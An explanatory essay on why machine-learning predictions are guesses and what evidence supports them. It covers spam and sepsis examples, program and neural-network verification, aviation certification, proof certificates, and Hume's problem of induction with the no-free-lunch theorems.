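# Why machine learning predictions are guesses, and what evidence can support them

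## How a learned model differs from a written algorithm

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. To make a spam filter, an engineer can collect several thousand old messages, mark each one "spam" or "not spam", and run a procedure that finds features on which the two groups differ. The result is a program that classifies new messages by those features. Engineers use the same approach to recognise objects in photographs, flag fraudulent payments, help read medical scans and produce text. The output of such a program is usually called a prediction, even when it isn't about the future. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) applies the word to any conjecture about something uncertain, including existing facts that nobody has looked up.

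Sorting a list of numbers is a task of another kind, because it has a *specification*: an exact statement of what output is correct for each permitted input. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before, and no number may be smaller than the one in front of it. A programmer writes instructions to meet that statement, anyone can check an output against it, and for many such programs a mathematician can prove that every output will pass. A spam filter also runs on exact instructions, and the computer does its arithmetic just as reliably. But there is no exact statement of which messages are spam, so there is nothing to prove the filter's answers against. The same holds for a filter whose rules a person typed in by hand. (The law draws its line elsewhere. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*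 (2025) count expert systems built from hand-written medical rules as AI, and leave out a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.)

### Why people use learning

People use machine learning mostly because they cannot write a specification for the task. In the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) contrast sorting with recognising a cat, for which they see no obvious way to hard-code an algorithm. A computer receives a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels as 1.44 million numbers between 0 and 255, all of which change when the camera moves. Cats also curl up, sit in shadow and hide behind furniture, and nobody knows how to write rules for which grids of numbers show a cat.

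The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules by hand to catch spam (Graham, 2002, *A Plan for Spam*). A search for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and each time he tightened the rules, they flagged more legitimate messages. People also disagree about which messages are spam, because some want newsletters that others consider junk. Graham therefore wanted each user to define spam for themselves by pressing one of two delete buttons, one for spam and one for other mail.

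Early sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors want to catch before it becomes obvious, is harder still. The first consensus definition, from the 1990s, could almost be programmed because it used temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. According to *Diagnostic Challenges in Sepsis*, many intensive-care patients meet those criteria whatever the reason for their admission, while some patients with severe infection and failing organs do not. The third definition describes sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", but no instrument measures whether a response is dysregulated. The review *Defining Sepsis* (2026) still finds no gold standard, meaning a reference test that settles whether a patient has the condition.

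In all three cases people can label examples even though they cannot state the rule. They do it very well for cats and less well for sepsis.

### Supervised learning, step by step

Learning from labelled examples is called *supervised learning*. The examples used to make the model are its *training data*. Each example pairs an input, such as the words in an e-mail, with a *label*, the answer somebody recorded for it. The label may be wrong. Graham had about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones.

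The next part is a formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Graham's filter has one for each word, an estimate of the probability that a message containing the word is spam. In his mail, the estimate was 0.97 for "sex" and 0.99 for "sexy". For a message with both words, the filter multiplies the two estimates (0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603), then subtracts each from 1 and multiplies the results (0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003). It divides the first product by the sum of both products, which gives 0.9997. The filter does this with the fifteen words in the message whose estimates are furthest from 0.5, and treats the message as spam if the result exceeds 0.9. The *model* is the formula with its numbers filled in, a function that turns an input into a prediction. The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that takes training data and returns a model.

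Graham's learning algorithm mostly counts how often each word occurs in each pile. Counting is not enough when thousands of parameters act together. The simplest image classifier in the Stanford lecture sorts 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten categories and has 30,730 parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. For such models, the designers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label. The obvious loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over the training data is the *training error*, the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. But the training error doesn't help much in searching for better parameters, because a slight change to a parameter usually doesn't change the number of mistakes. Designers therefore use a smoother loss, such as the square of the difference between prediction and label.

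*Fitting*, or training, means adjusting the parameters until the average loss is small. In gradient descent, the standard method, the computer works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the average loss, adjusts every parameter a little in that direction, and repeats. This calculation uses only the training examples.

The computer then applies the finished formula to new inputs. The purpose of training is *generalisation*, which means giving right answers on cases that were not in the training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, define two kinds of error. Training error is the fraction of training examples that the model gets wrong, which anyone can count. The *true error*, P[h(X) ≠ Y], is the probability that the model h gives the wrong label to a new case (X, Y) drawn from the population of interest.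 Nobody can count the true error without the whole population, so people test the model on *held-out data*, which are labelled examples kept out of training. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, note that the loss on held-out data is often larger than on the training data. A large gap is the sign of *overfitting*, a close fit to the training examples that does not carry over to other cases.

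The theory usually connects past cases to future ones by assuming that both are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the *i.i.d. assumption*). The training data cannot establish this assumption, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial one about the "uniformity of nature".

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, also learns from labeled examples, but no one has to label them because the text supplies the labels. The input is a passage up to some point, and the label is the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). This is called *self-supervised learning*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In *pretraining*, the model comes to approximate the distribution of language in a huge body of text. In *post-training*, the developers refine the model, often to reduce false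 statements. To write an answer, the system computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

### An example worked by hand

A model f(x) = wx, with the single parameter w, can be trained on three examples whose inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the labels 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Its average squared loss is 5(1 − w)²/3. Training starts at w = 0, where the loss is about 1.67, and each step moves w against the slope of the loss by one tenth of that slope. Each step closes a third of the distance between w and 1, so w goes 0, 0.33, 0.56, 0.70 and on towards 1, where the loss is zero. The fitted model is f(x) = x, which predicts 3 for the new input 3.

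For any number c, the curve f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes exactly through every training example. The added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2 because one of its three factors is zero at each of those points. At 3 the product of the factors is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the prediction is 3 + 6c.

| c | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(½) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.875 | 9 |
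| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.3125 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.25 | 63 |

Setting c = (t − 3)/6 makes the prediction at 3 equal any chosen number t, with no error on the training data. The column for ½ shows that predictions can also vary within the range of the examples. A fourth example, (3, 3), would force c to be zero, but one could then add a term c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), with c free again, and the prediction at 4 would be undetermined. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly point out that any number of classifiers fit given data perfectly but behave differently on cases outside it.

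Most people would still answer 3. The fitted model did too, because the formula wx allows only straight lines through zero. A learning algorithm's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one pattern over others that fit the data equally well. Here the bias came from the person who chose the formula. The straight line is right if x is a number of identical coins and y is their weight. But the same three examples would also fit a tank 2.5 units deep, where x is the hours a tap has been running and y is the depth of the water, and then the answer at 3 is 2.5. The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this dependence on bias.

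### How a prediction can go wrong

Sometimes the inputs do not determine the outcome. Hardt and Recht try to predict the sex of each abalone, a kind of sea snail, in a population from the number of rings on its shell. Even with the entire population counted, the best possible rule (male up to eight rings, female from nine) makes many mistakes, because males and females are nearly equally common at most ring counts. Counting more snails would not help, but another measurement, such as shell length, might. The course text *Decisions* (2025) reports that about 61% of Norwegians aged 85 to 89 in 2022 were women, so anyone who guesses "woman" from age alone will be wrong about 39% of the time in that group.

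Labels can also be wrong. A user may press the wrong delete button, or two doctors may read the same chart differently. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* that diagnosing sepsis means interpreting nonspecific signs and can be subjective. A model that perfectly matches such labels repeats their mistakes. People use *noise* for both errors in labels or inputs and variation in outcomes that the inputs do not determine. The word suits errors better than variation, since among those elderly Norwegians neither sex is the "true" answer and the other an error.

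Relevant cases may be missing from the training data. Graham's filter must assign a probability even to words it has never seen, and he chose 0.4 by trial and error. Language models have a similar problem with isolated facts. Kalai and colleagues asked one three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A birthday can't be worked out from a person's name, so a model has little to go on when the date appears only once in the training text or not at all. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

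A model may also have learned a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not the one the designers wanted. Graham is a programmer, so "perl" and "python", the names of two programming languages, were strong signs of a legitimate message in his mail. An advertisement full of such words got through his filter. A shortcut can also lead to a right answer. The word "republic" scored high as a sign of spam because of a well-known family of Nigerian scam letters, and it helped catch an unrelated piece of spam. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the intended pattern.

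Finally, the cases a model is used on may differ from those it was trained on, which is called *distribution shift*. Spammers respell words to get past filters, so Graham wanted filters to keep learning from each user's mail. A less obvious shift can occur when physicists train a classifier on simulated particles and apply it to data from a real detector. Even if each particle is simulated perfectly, the proportions of particle types may differ, and Duarte and colleagues warn that the model's probabilities are then wrong. Suppose a reading is nine times as common for the particle of interest as for the background. A model trained on equal numbers of both will give a 90% probability that the reading came from the particle of interest. If only one real event in a hundred involves that particle, the correct probability is about 8%.

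### What "guess" means

A guess here means an inference that goes beyond the evidence. The European Commission similarly describes a prediction as "an estimate about an unknown value" from known ones. A prediction can be a guess even when the model has no training error. In the three-point example, the model's answer at 3 depends on the examples and on an assumption that they do not contain.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study of aircraft systems, stresses that a trained model that no longer learns is deterministic, so calling its predictions guesses does not imply that it answers at random. It always gives the same response to the same input, so it is either always right or always wrong on that input. Its chance of failure is the total probability of the inputs on which it errs. Chatbots, however, usually pick each word partly at random,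 which is how the same question can produce three different birthdays for one person.

A guess can still be accurate and well supported. Graham reported that, on his own mail, his learned filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. It did far better than his hand-written rules, and its record is a reason to rely on it for similar mail.

Some guesses are more likely to be right than others, but a bare "yes" doesn't show how likely. *Decisions* describes a doctor choosing among three treatments. The mild one is best if the probability of disease is below 25%, the intensive one if it is above 75%, and the intermediate one if it is in between. If a model answers only "disease present", the doctor can't choose between the intermediate and intensive treatments. A stated probability would let the doctor choose, provided the model has good *calibration*, meaning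 that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of disease, about 80% should turn out to have it.

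## What can be proved about programs, trained networks and single answers

A proof that a program meets its specification covers every permitted input, including inputs nobody has tried, which testing can rarely do. But the proof needs an exact specification, and it holds only if the computer behaves as the proof assumes. For example, a respected author proved a binary search program correct, but it still contained a bug.

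### Binary search

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list much as a person finds a name in a telephone book. Its short specification requires the program to take a list in ascending order and a number, called the key, and either return a position where the key appears or report that the key is absent. The program keeps two positions, *low* and *high*, starting at the two ends of the list. At each step it computes *mid*, the average of low and high rounded down, and compares the entry there with the key. If the entry is smaller than the key, low becomes mid + 1. If it is larger, high becomes mid − 1. If they are equal, the program returns mid. If low ever passes high, the program reports that the key is absent.

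The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first step and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that if the key is in the list, its position is between low and high, inclusive. This is true at the start, when the range is the whole list. If it is true before a step and the entry at mid is too small, then every entry to the left of mid is also too small, because the list is in ascending order. Moving low to mid + 1 therefore cannot discard the key. The same reasoning applies, with the directions reversed, when the entry is too large. Each step also removes at least one position from the range, so the program eventually finds the key or runs out of positions. If no positions remain, the invariant implies that the key is not in the list, so "absent" is the right answer.

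*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces proofs that programs are correct to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct by a method that Floyd generalized in 1967.

Jon Bentley proved a version of binary search correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986), and tested it too. Joshua Bloch later wrote the version in Java's standard library. Both contained the same bug, which Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006) after the library version broke somebody's program. To find the midpoint, the program adds the first and last positions still being searched and halves the sum. Java's ordinary whole numbers only go up to 2,147,483,647, and a sum beyond that limit wraps round to a negative number. If the key is in the right half of a list of 1.5 billion entries, the second step adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999. The sum is 2,249,999,999,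 which the computer stores as −2,044,967,297. Half of that is a negative position, so the program stops with an error. The bug had been in the library for about nine years, because it only appears in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote his book.

The invariant argument is correct for whole numbers of unlimited size. It assumes that mid is the average of low and high, which is true on a real machine only while their sum stays within the limit. A proof about the machine's own arithmetic would have to show that low + high never exceeds 2³¹ − 1, and attempting it would have exposed the bug. One repair is to compute low + (high − low)/2, in which no intermediate value exceeds high. Bloch also offered a repair for C and C++, but a reader found that the C standard did not guarantee it would work. Bloch advises testing programs as well as proving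 them correct.

### What a proof takes for granted

The philosopher James Fetzer objected to program verification in principle because of this sort of gap. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program in a computer is part of a physical process, and deduction cannot guarantee what a physical object will do. He concluded that program verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, "is not even a theoretical possibility".

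Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) protested in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer. They said he was attacking a straw man, since the technical literature was careful about the limits of proofs and he cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. They added that his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that he had found the promise in work by the computer scientists Hoare and Dijkstra. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. He denied having called verification useless, and said that people should not pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

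By this point the dispute was mostly about what anyone had claimed. Lawrence Paulson, who works on machine-checked proof, grants that a proof concerns a mathematical model of the computer. But physicists also prove theorems about models, and Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the Moon. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) argues that the objection works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof, still test its speed, the code that the proof assumes to be correct, and whether the functions it offers to other programs are the ones they intended. A later essay, *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* (Paulson, 2025), uses sorting as an example of choosing what to prove. A programmer can prove that the output is a sorted rearrangement of the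 input, and rely on tests for the running time.

Fetzer was right that some induction remains. We believe a processor will add correctly tomorrow because of past cases, and we trust a spam filter for the same reason. But the evidence for the processor includes every program run on every processor of that type, while the evidence for the filter is only its own record.

### Verified and unverified compilers

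Experiments on compilers have tested how much a proof helps in practice. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a machine. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly, so nobody needed to know the right output in advance. But each test program had to have only one possible meaning, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and avoid depending on another 52 that it leaves unspecified.

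In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of the widely used compiler GCC, which came with Ubuntu Linux, mistranslated a tiny function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

One of the eleven compilers, CompCert, comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. The proof did not cover the whole compiler, and Yang and colleagues found mistakes in the parts outside it. Six bugs were in the unverified front end, which processes the source code first. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on a number that must fit into 16 bits. After about six years of processor time, they had found no bugs in CompCert's middle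 part, where compilers rearrange code to make it faster, although they had found some in that part of every other compiler. The developer then extended the proof to more of the front end.

This is good evidence that the proof made a difference, because the same people ran the same kind of test on all the compilers, and the bugs they found in CompCert were all in parts the proof didn't cover. The evidence is limited because Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, text strings or functions that call themselves. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later pointed out that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right.

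### Bounds on a trained network

A trained network is also a program. Its formula and all its parameters are known, so one can prove things about its outputs. The simplest method, *interval propagation*, works with ranges of numbers instead of single inputs.

A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest, which gives 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and these two subtractions show that the output lies between 0.1 and 0.5 for all of the infinitely many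 inputs in those ranges. A verifier repeats this for every unit, layer by layer, until it has a range for each final output. If the range for "cat" lies entirely above the range for every other label, the network outputs "cat" for every input in the starting ranges.

The computed ranges always contain the true ones, but they are often too wide. Suppose the next unit adds x₂ back, so that its output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Interval propagation gives a range from 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. For these inputs, however, the output equals x₁, which stays between 0.4 and 0.6. An engineer therefore can't use the computed range to prove that the output stays at or below 0.7, even though it does.

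Splitting the problem helps. With x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2, the first unit gives 0.2 to 0.5 and the sum is 0.3 to 0.7. With x₂ between 0.2 and 0.3, the first unit gives 0.1 to 0.4 and the sum is again 0.3 to 0.7. Together the two halves prove the limit. One can also carry formulas such as x₁ − x₂ through the network instead of bare ranges, so that x₂ cancels out. The best verifiers combine the two techniques. Splitting becomes expensive, though, because a unit whose input may be either positive or negative has two cases to consider, and n such units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. (Some researchers try to shorten the proofs by first working out how a network computes its answers, and some tools settle for guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.)

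### What verifiers have proved about networks

An annual competition tests tools for verifying neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, find a counterexample (a permitted input that breaks it), or leave the case unsettled. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

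| Networks | Parameters per network | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules for the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | Right class for a sentence and its rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Stability, direction of change, permitted range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
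| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 45 collision-avoidance networks known as ACAS Xu are the classic case. Each has 300 units, takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, and chooses among five pieces of advice about turning. The properties to be proved are rules that make sense to a pilot, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Researchers' first attempts at these proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases, with less than two minutes for each. The 47 counterexamples are also useful to engineers, because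 each is an exact situation in which a network breaks a rule.

For image classifiers, the usual property to prove is *local robustness*. The engineer picks one picture and a small number ε, and the tool tries to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε. This guarantee can be modest. One set of cases in the competition concerns a camera in a room, and the permitted movements include shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

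The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network's properties are to prove. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000, yet 77 of their 200 cases remained unsettled. Large language models belong to the same broad family but are vastly bigger. The winner's overall rate of 94% doesn't predict results for other networks either, because the people who proposed the cases chose them, sometimes leaving out the easy ones.

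Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from one tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. A claim of proof is harder to check, but the organisers can catch a false one if another tool finds a valid counterexample, or if somebody built the case with a known answer. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network uses rounded numbers, much as Bentley's proof left out the limits of machine arithmetic. A result very close to the boundary can therefore change with the software that runs the network.

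Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also help users judge verifiers that no person wrote line by line, such as the runner-up, Vibecheck. Its makers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 cases in the main track with no recorded mistakes.

### Why "the label is right" is not among the properties

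Proving that a network recognises cats would require an exact statement of which grids of numbers show a cat. More generally, Pai defines a model f as correct if f(x) = g(x) for every input x, where g is the true function from inputs to answers, and g is usually unknown. Local robustness can be proved without knowing g, because it only compares the network's answer on one input with its answers on nearby inputs. If a network mistakes a particular cat for a dog, a verifier may well prove that it also calls every nearby picture a dog.

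*Certified accuracy* comes closer to what people want. It is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, one network labelled 83.54% of the test pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.04% for changes of up to 2 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, labelled 57.19% correctly, and its certified accuracy was 35.49%.

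Even here, people supplied the correct labels by looking at the test pictures. The proof extends each label only to a neighbourhood of very similar pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, and a change of up to 2 steps either way covers five of those values. Covering every possible picture would take about 52³⁰⁷² such neighbourhoods, a number with more than 5,000 digits. Most would contain only visual noise, but a new photograph of a cat will almost certainly fall outside the few thousand that existing proofs cover.

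For the chatbot filters, a counterexample is not always a real failure, and a proof does not cover everything a user might type. These filters are meant to recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. Each filter receives a sentence as a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks whether the filter correctly classifies every point in a box that contains the numbers for one sentence and a set of rewordings. It found a misclassified point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but such a point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A rewording that nobody thought of may also lie outside the box, where a proof does not apply.

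### Written and learned software in aircraft

Aviation has long had rules for deciding when software is fit to fly. The main guideline for software written by programmers, DO-178C, concentrates on how they work. They must write down what the software has to do, trace those requirements through to the code and the tests, and work more rigorously the worse the effects of a failure would be. Regulators also limit how often a dangerous failure may occur, but engineers apply these limits to hardware. Pai explains that the prevailing software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and aim to find and correct mistakes made during development.

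This suits a learned model less well. Its code may carry out every multiplication correctly while the model still fails to recognise a sign, and engineers cannot trace individual parameters to requirements. Pai expects future rules to require a numerical limit as well as a careful process, and works through an example. A camera on an aircraft watches for No Entry signs at an airport, and a warning sounds if the pilot is about to pass one. The safety analysis allows missed signs to cause at most 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the allowance to 2 in 10,000 per sign. The system looks at twelve successive images and confirms a sign if it appears in enough of them. From this, Pai derives how often the model may miss a sign in a single image. Engineers must then estimate from images whether a model stays below that limit, allowing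 for the fact that errors on twelve images of the same sign in the same fog are likely to occur together.

Aviation still had no final rules for learned components in 2025, when Pai described the industry's guidelines as unfinished. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint guideline, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them. Generative AI is to follow, as Unmanned Airspace's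 *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference still described its approach in terms of NPA 2025-07 and a "proposed" third issue of its concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026).

### Checking a single answer

For some tasks, nobody has to trust the program, because the answer is easy to check. Suppose a language model guesses that 8051 = 83 × 97. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the guess, however the model arrived at it. The factors serve as a *certificate*, information that lets a simple procedure confirm an answer. With a reliable check, even a model that is right once in a thousand attempts can be useful, because wrong guesses only waste time.

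A mathematical proof can also serve as a certificate if it is written in a formal language, because a computer can then check that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, describe modern AI for mathematics and programming as a combination of a language model, which proposes a proof or program using learned probabilities, and a deductive verifier, which checks the proposal.

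In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true together. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. Faster methods existed, but according to the hypothesis every method must take time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, a widely used proof checker, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A mathematician who distrusts language models can accept the result without knowing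 how the model found it, because she only has to trust the checker and the formal statement it checked.

A proof checker does not check whether a statement expresses what people meant, so people need to read the statement carefully. Suppose someone specifies sorting but forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor had the same kind of gap. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, people have to confirm that the formal definitions of 3-SAT and running time match the usual ones.

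Engineers can also build a program around a model so that one property holds whatever the model predicts. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a list of harmful web addresses. It sometimes flags an address that is not on the list, but it never misses one that is. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska et al., 2018) proposed a version that uses a trained classifier to save memory. Engineers run the classifier on the entire list and put every address it misses into an ordinary Bloom filter as a backup. If the list has a million addresses and the classifier recognises 600,000, the backup holds the other 400,000. The program flags an address if either the classifier or the backup does, so it never misses one on the list.

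The program therefore flags every address on the list, because the classifier recognises each one or the backup contains it. This is true even if the classifier is bad, though the backup must then be larger. The proof assumes that the classifier gives the same answers in use as it did when the engineers built the backup, but a processor that rounds differently could change those answers. There is no such proof for the rate of false alarms, because it depends on which harmless addresses people will visit.

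Most tasks people use machine learning for, such as spam filtering and diagnosing sepsis, have no checker like multiplication or Lean. People can check a weather forecast the next day, but by then they have already acted on it. A record office can confirm a birthday, but once somebody has looked it up, the model's guess is hardly needed. A second doctor can review a diagnosis, but the review is another judgement and may repeat the first doctor's mistake.

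## Why past cases alone cannot settle the next one

When nobody can prove a prediction or check it in time, people rely on past cases. For example, if a filter has caught spam for a year, its owner expects it to catch tomorrow's. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies this kind of inference, and he found no argument that did. In the 1990s computer scientists proved a mathematical counterpart to his argument, the *no-free-lunch theorems*. One of these scientists concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, which is too strong, though a weaker conclusion holds.

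### Hume's dilemma

Philosophers call an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones *induction*. Hume's example was bread. Every loaf that looks a certain way has nourished us so far, so we expect the next one to nourish us too. This inference seems to need a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents Hume's argument about that premise as a dilemma.

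An argument that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones must use either pure reasoning or experience. Pure reasoning can establish only what we cannot deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that a loaf of bread that looks like all the others will poison us. Experience shows that unobserved cases have often turned out like observed ones in the past, but the argument is circular if it relies on this, because expecting the pattern to continue is another induction.

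Hume thought that our expectation that bread will nourish us, as it has before, comes from habit and not from reasoning. He did not object to relying on such expectations, and thought that habit may even be more reliable than reasoning.

Some philosophers accept that induction can be justified only by induction. They point out that nobody can justify deduction without using deduction either, so perhaps a basic form of reasoning only has to support itself. But a terrible rule can support itself too. Counter-induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened, has mostly failed so far, so anyone who follows it should expect it to succeed from now on.

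Pure reasoning does not show even that the next loaf will *probably* be nourishing, because the probability depends on a starting assumption that reasoning does not settle. The classic attempt, due to Laplace, concerns an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws N balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and w of them are white. The probability that the next ball is white is then (w + 1)/(N + 2). After 90 white balls in 100 draws, it is 91/102, or about 0.89. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every *proportion* of white balls was equally likely before the first draw. If every *sequence* of colours was equally likely instead, the probability stays at 1/2 however many white balls are drawn.

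### Grue

Even if we could prove that the future resembles the past, we would still not know in which respects. A 39-year-old woman has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but she will turn 40 on the next.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in 1955 with an invented word. An object is *grue* if it is observed before a certain time t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. Before t, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, and the rule "expect what has always held so far" supports both. But the first statement predicts that emeralds first observed from t onwards will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

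Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss it. Suppose people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where a bleen object is blue if observed before t and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date. We may have good reasons to prefer "green", but they do not come from the list of observed emeralds.

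As with the curves in the three-point example, a pattern fits the training data exactly as well as the same pattern with an exception that begins after the last training example.

### Eight bowls of oatmeal

The no-free-lunch theorems show by counting that past cases alone cannot settle the next one. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, and a learning algorithm has to predict which. Suppose the training data cover six kinds, none of them tasty. The other two kinds are both hot and bright, and only one of them reeks. There are four ways to label these two kinds, all consistent with the training data.

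| Truth about the odourless kind | Truth about the reeking kind | Error of "neither is tasty" | Error of "both are tasty" | Error of "only the reeking one is tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not tasty | not tasty | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| not tasty | tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| tasty | not tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| tasty | tasty | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Average** | | **1/2** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

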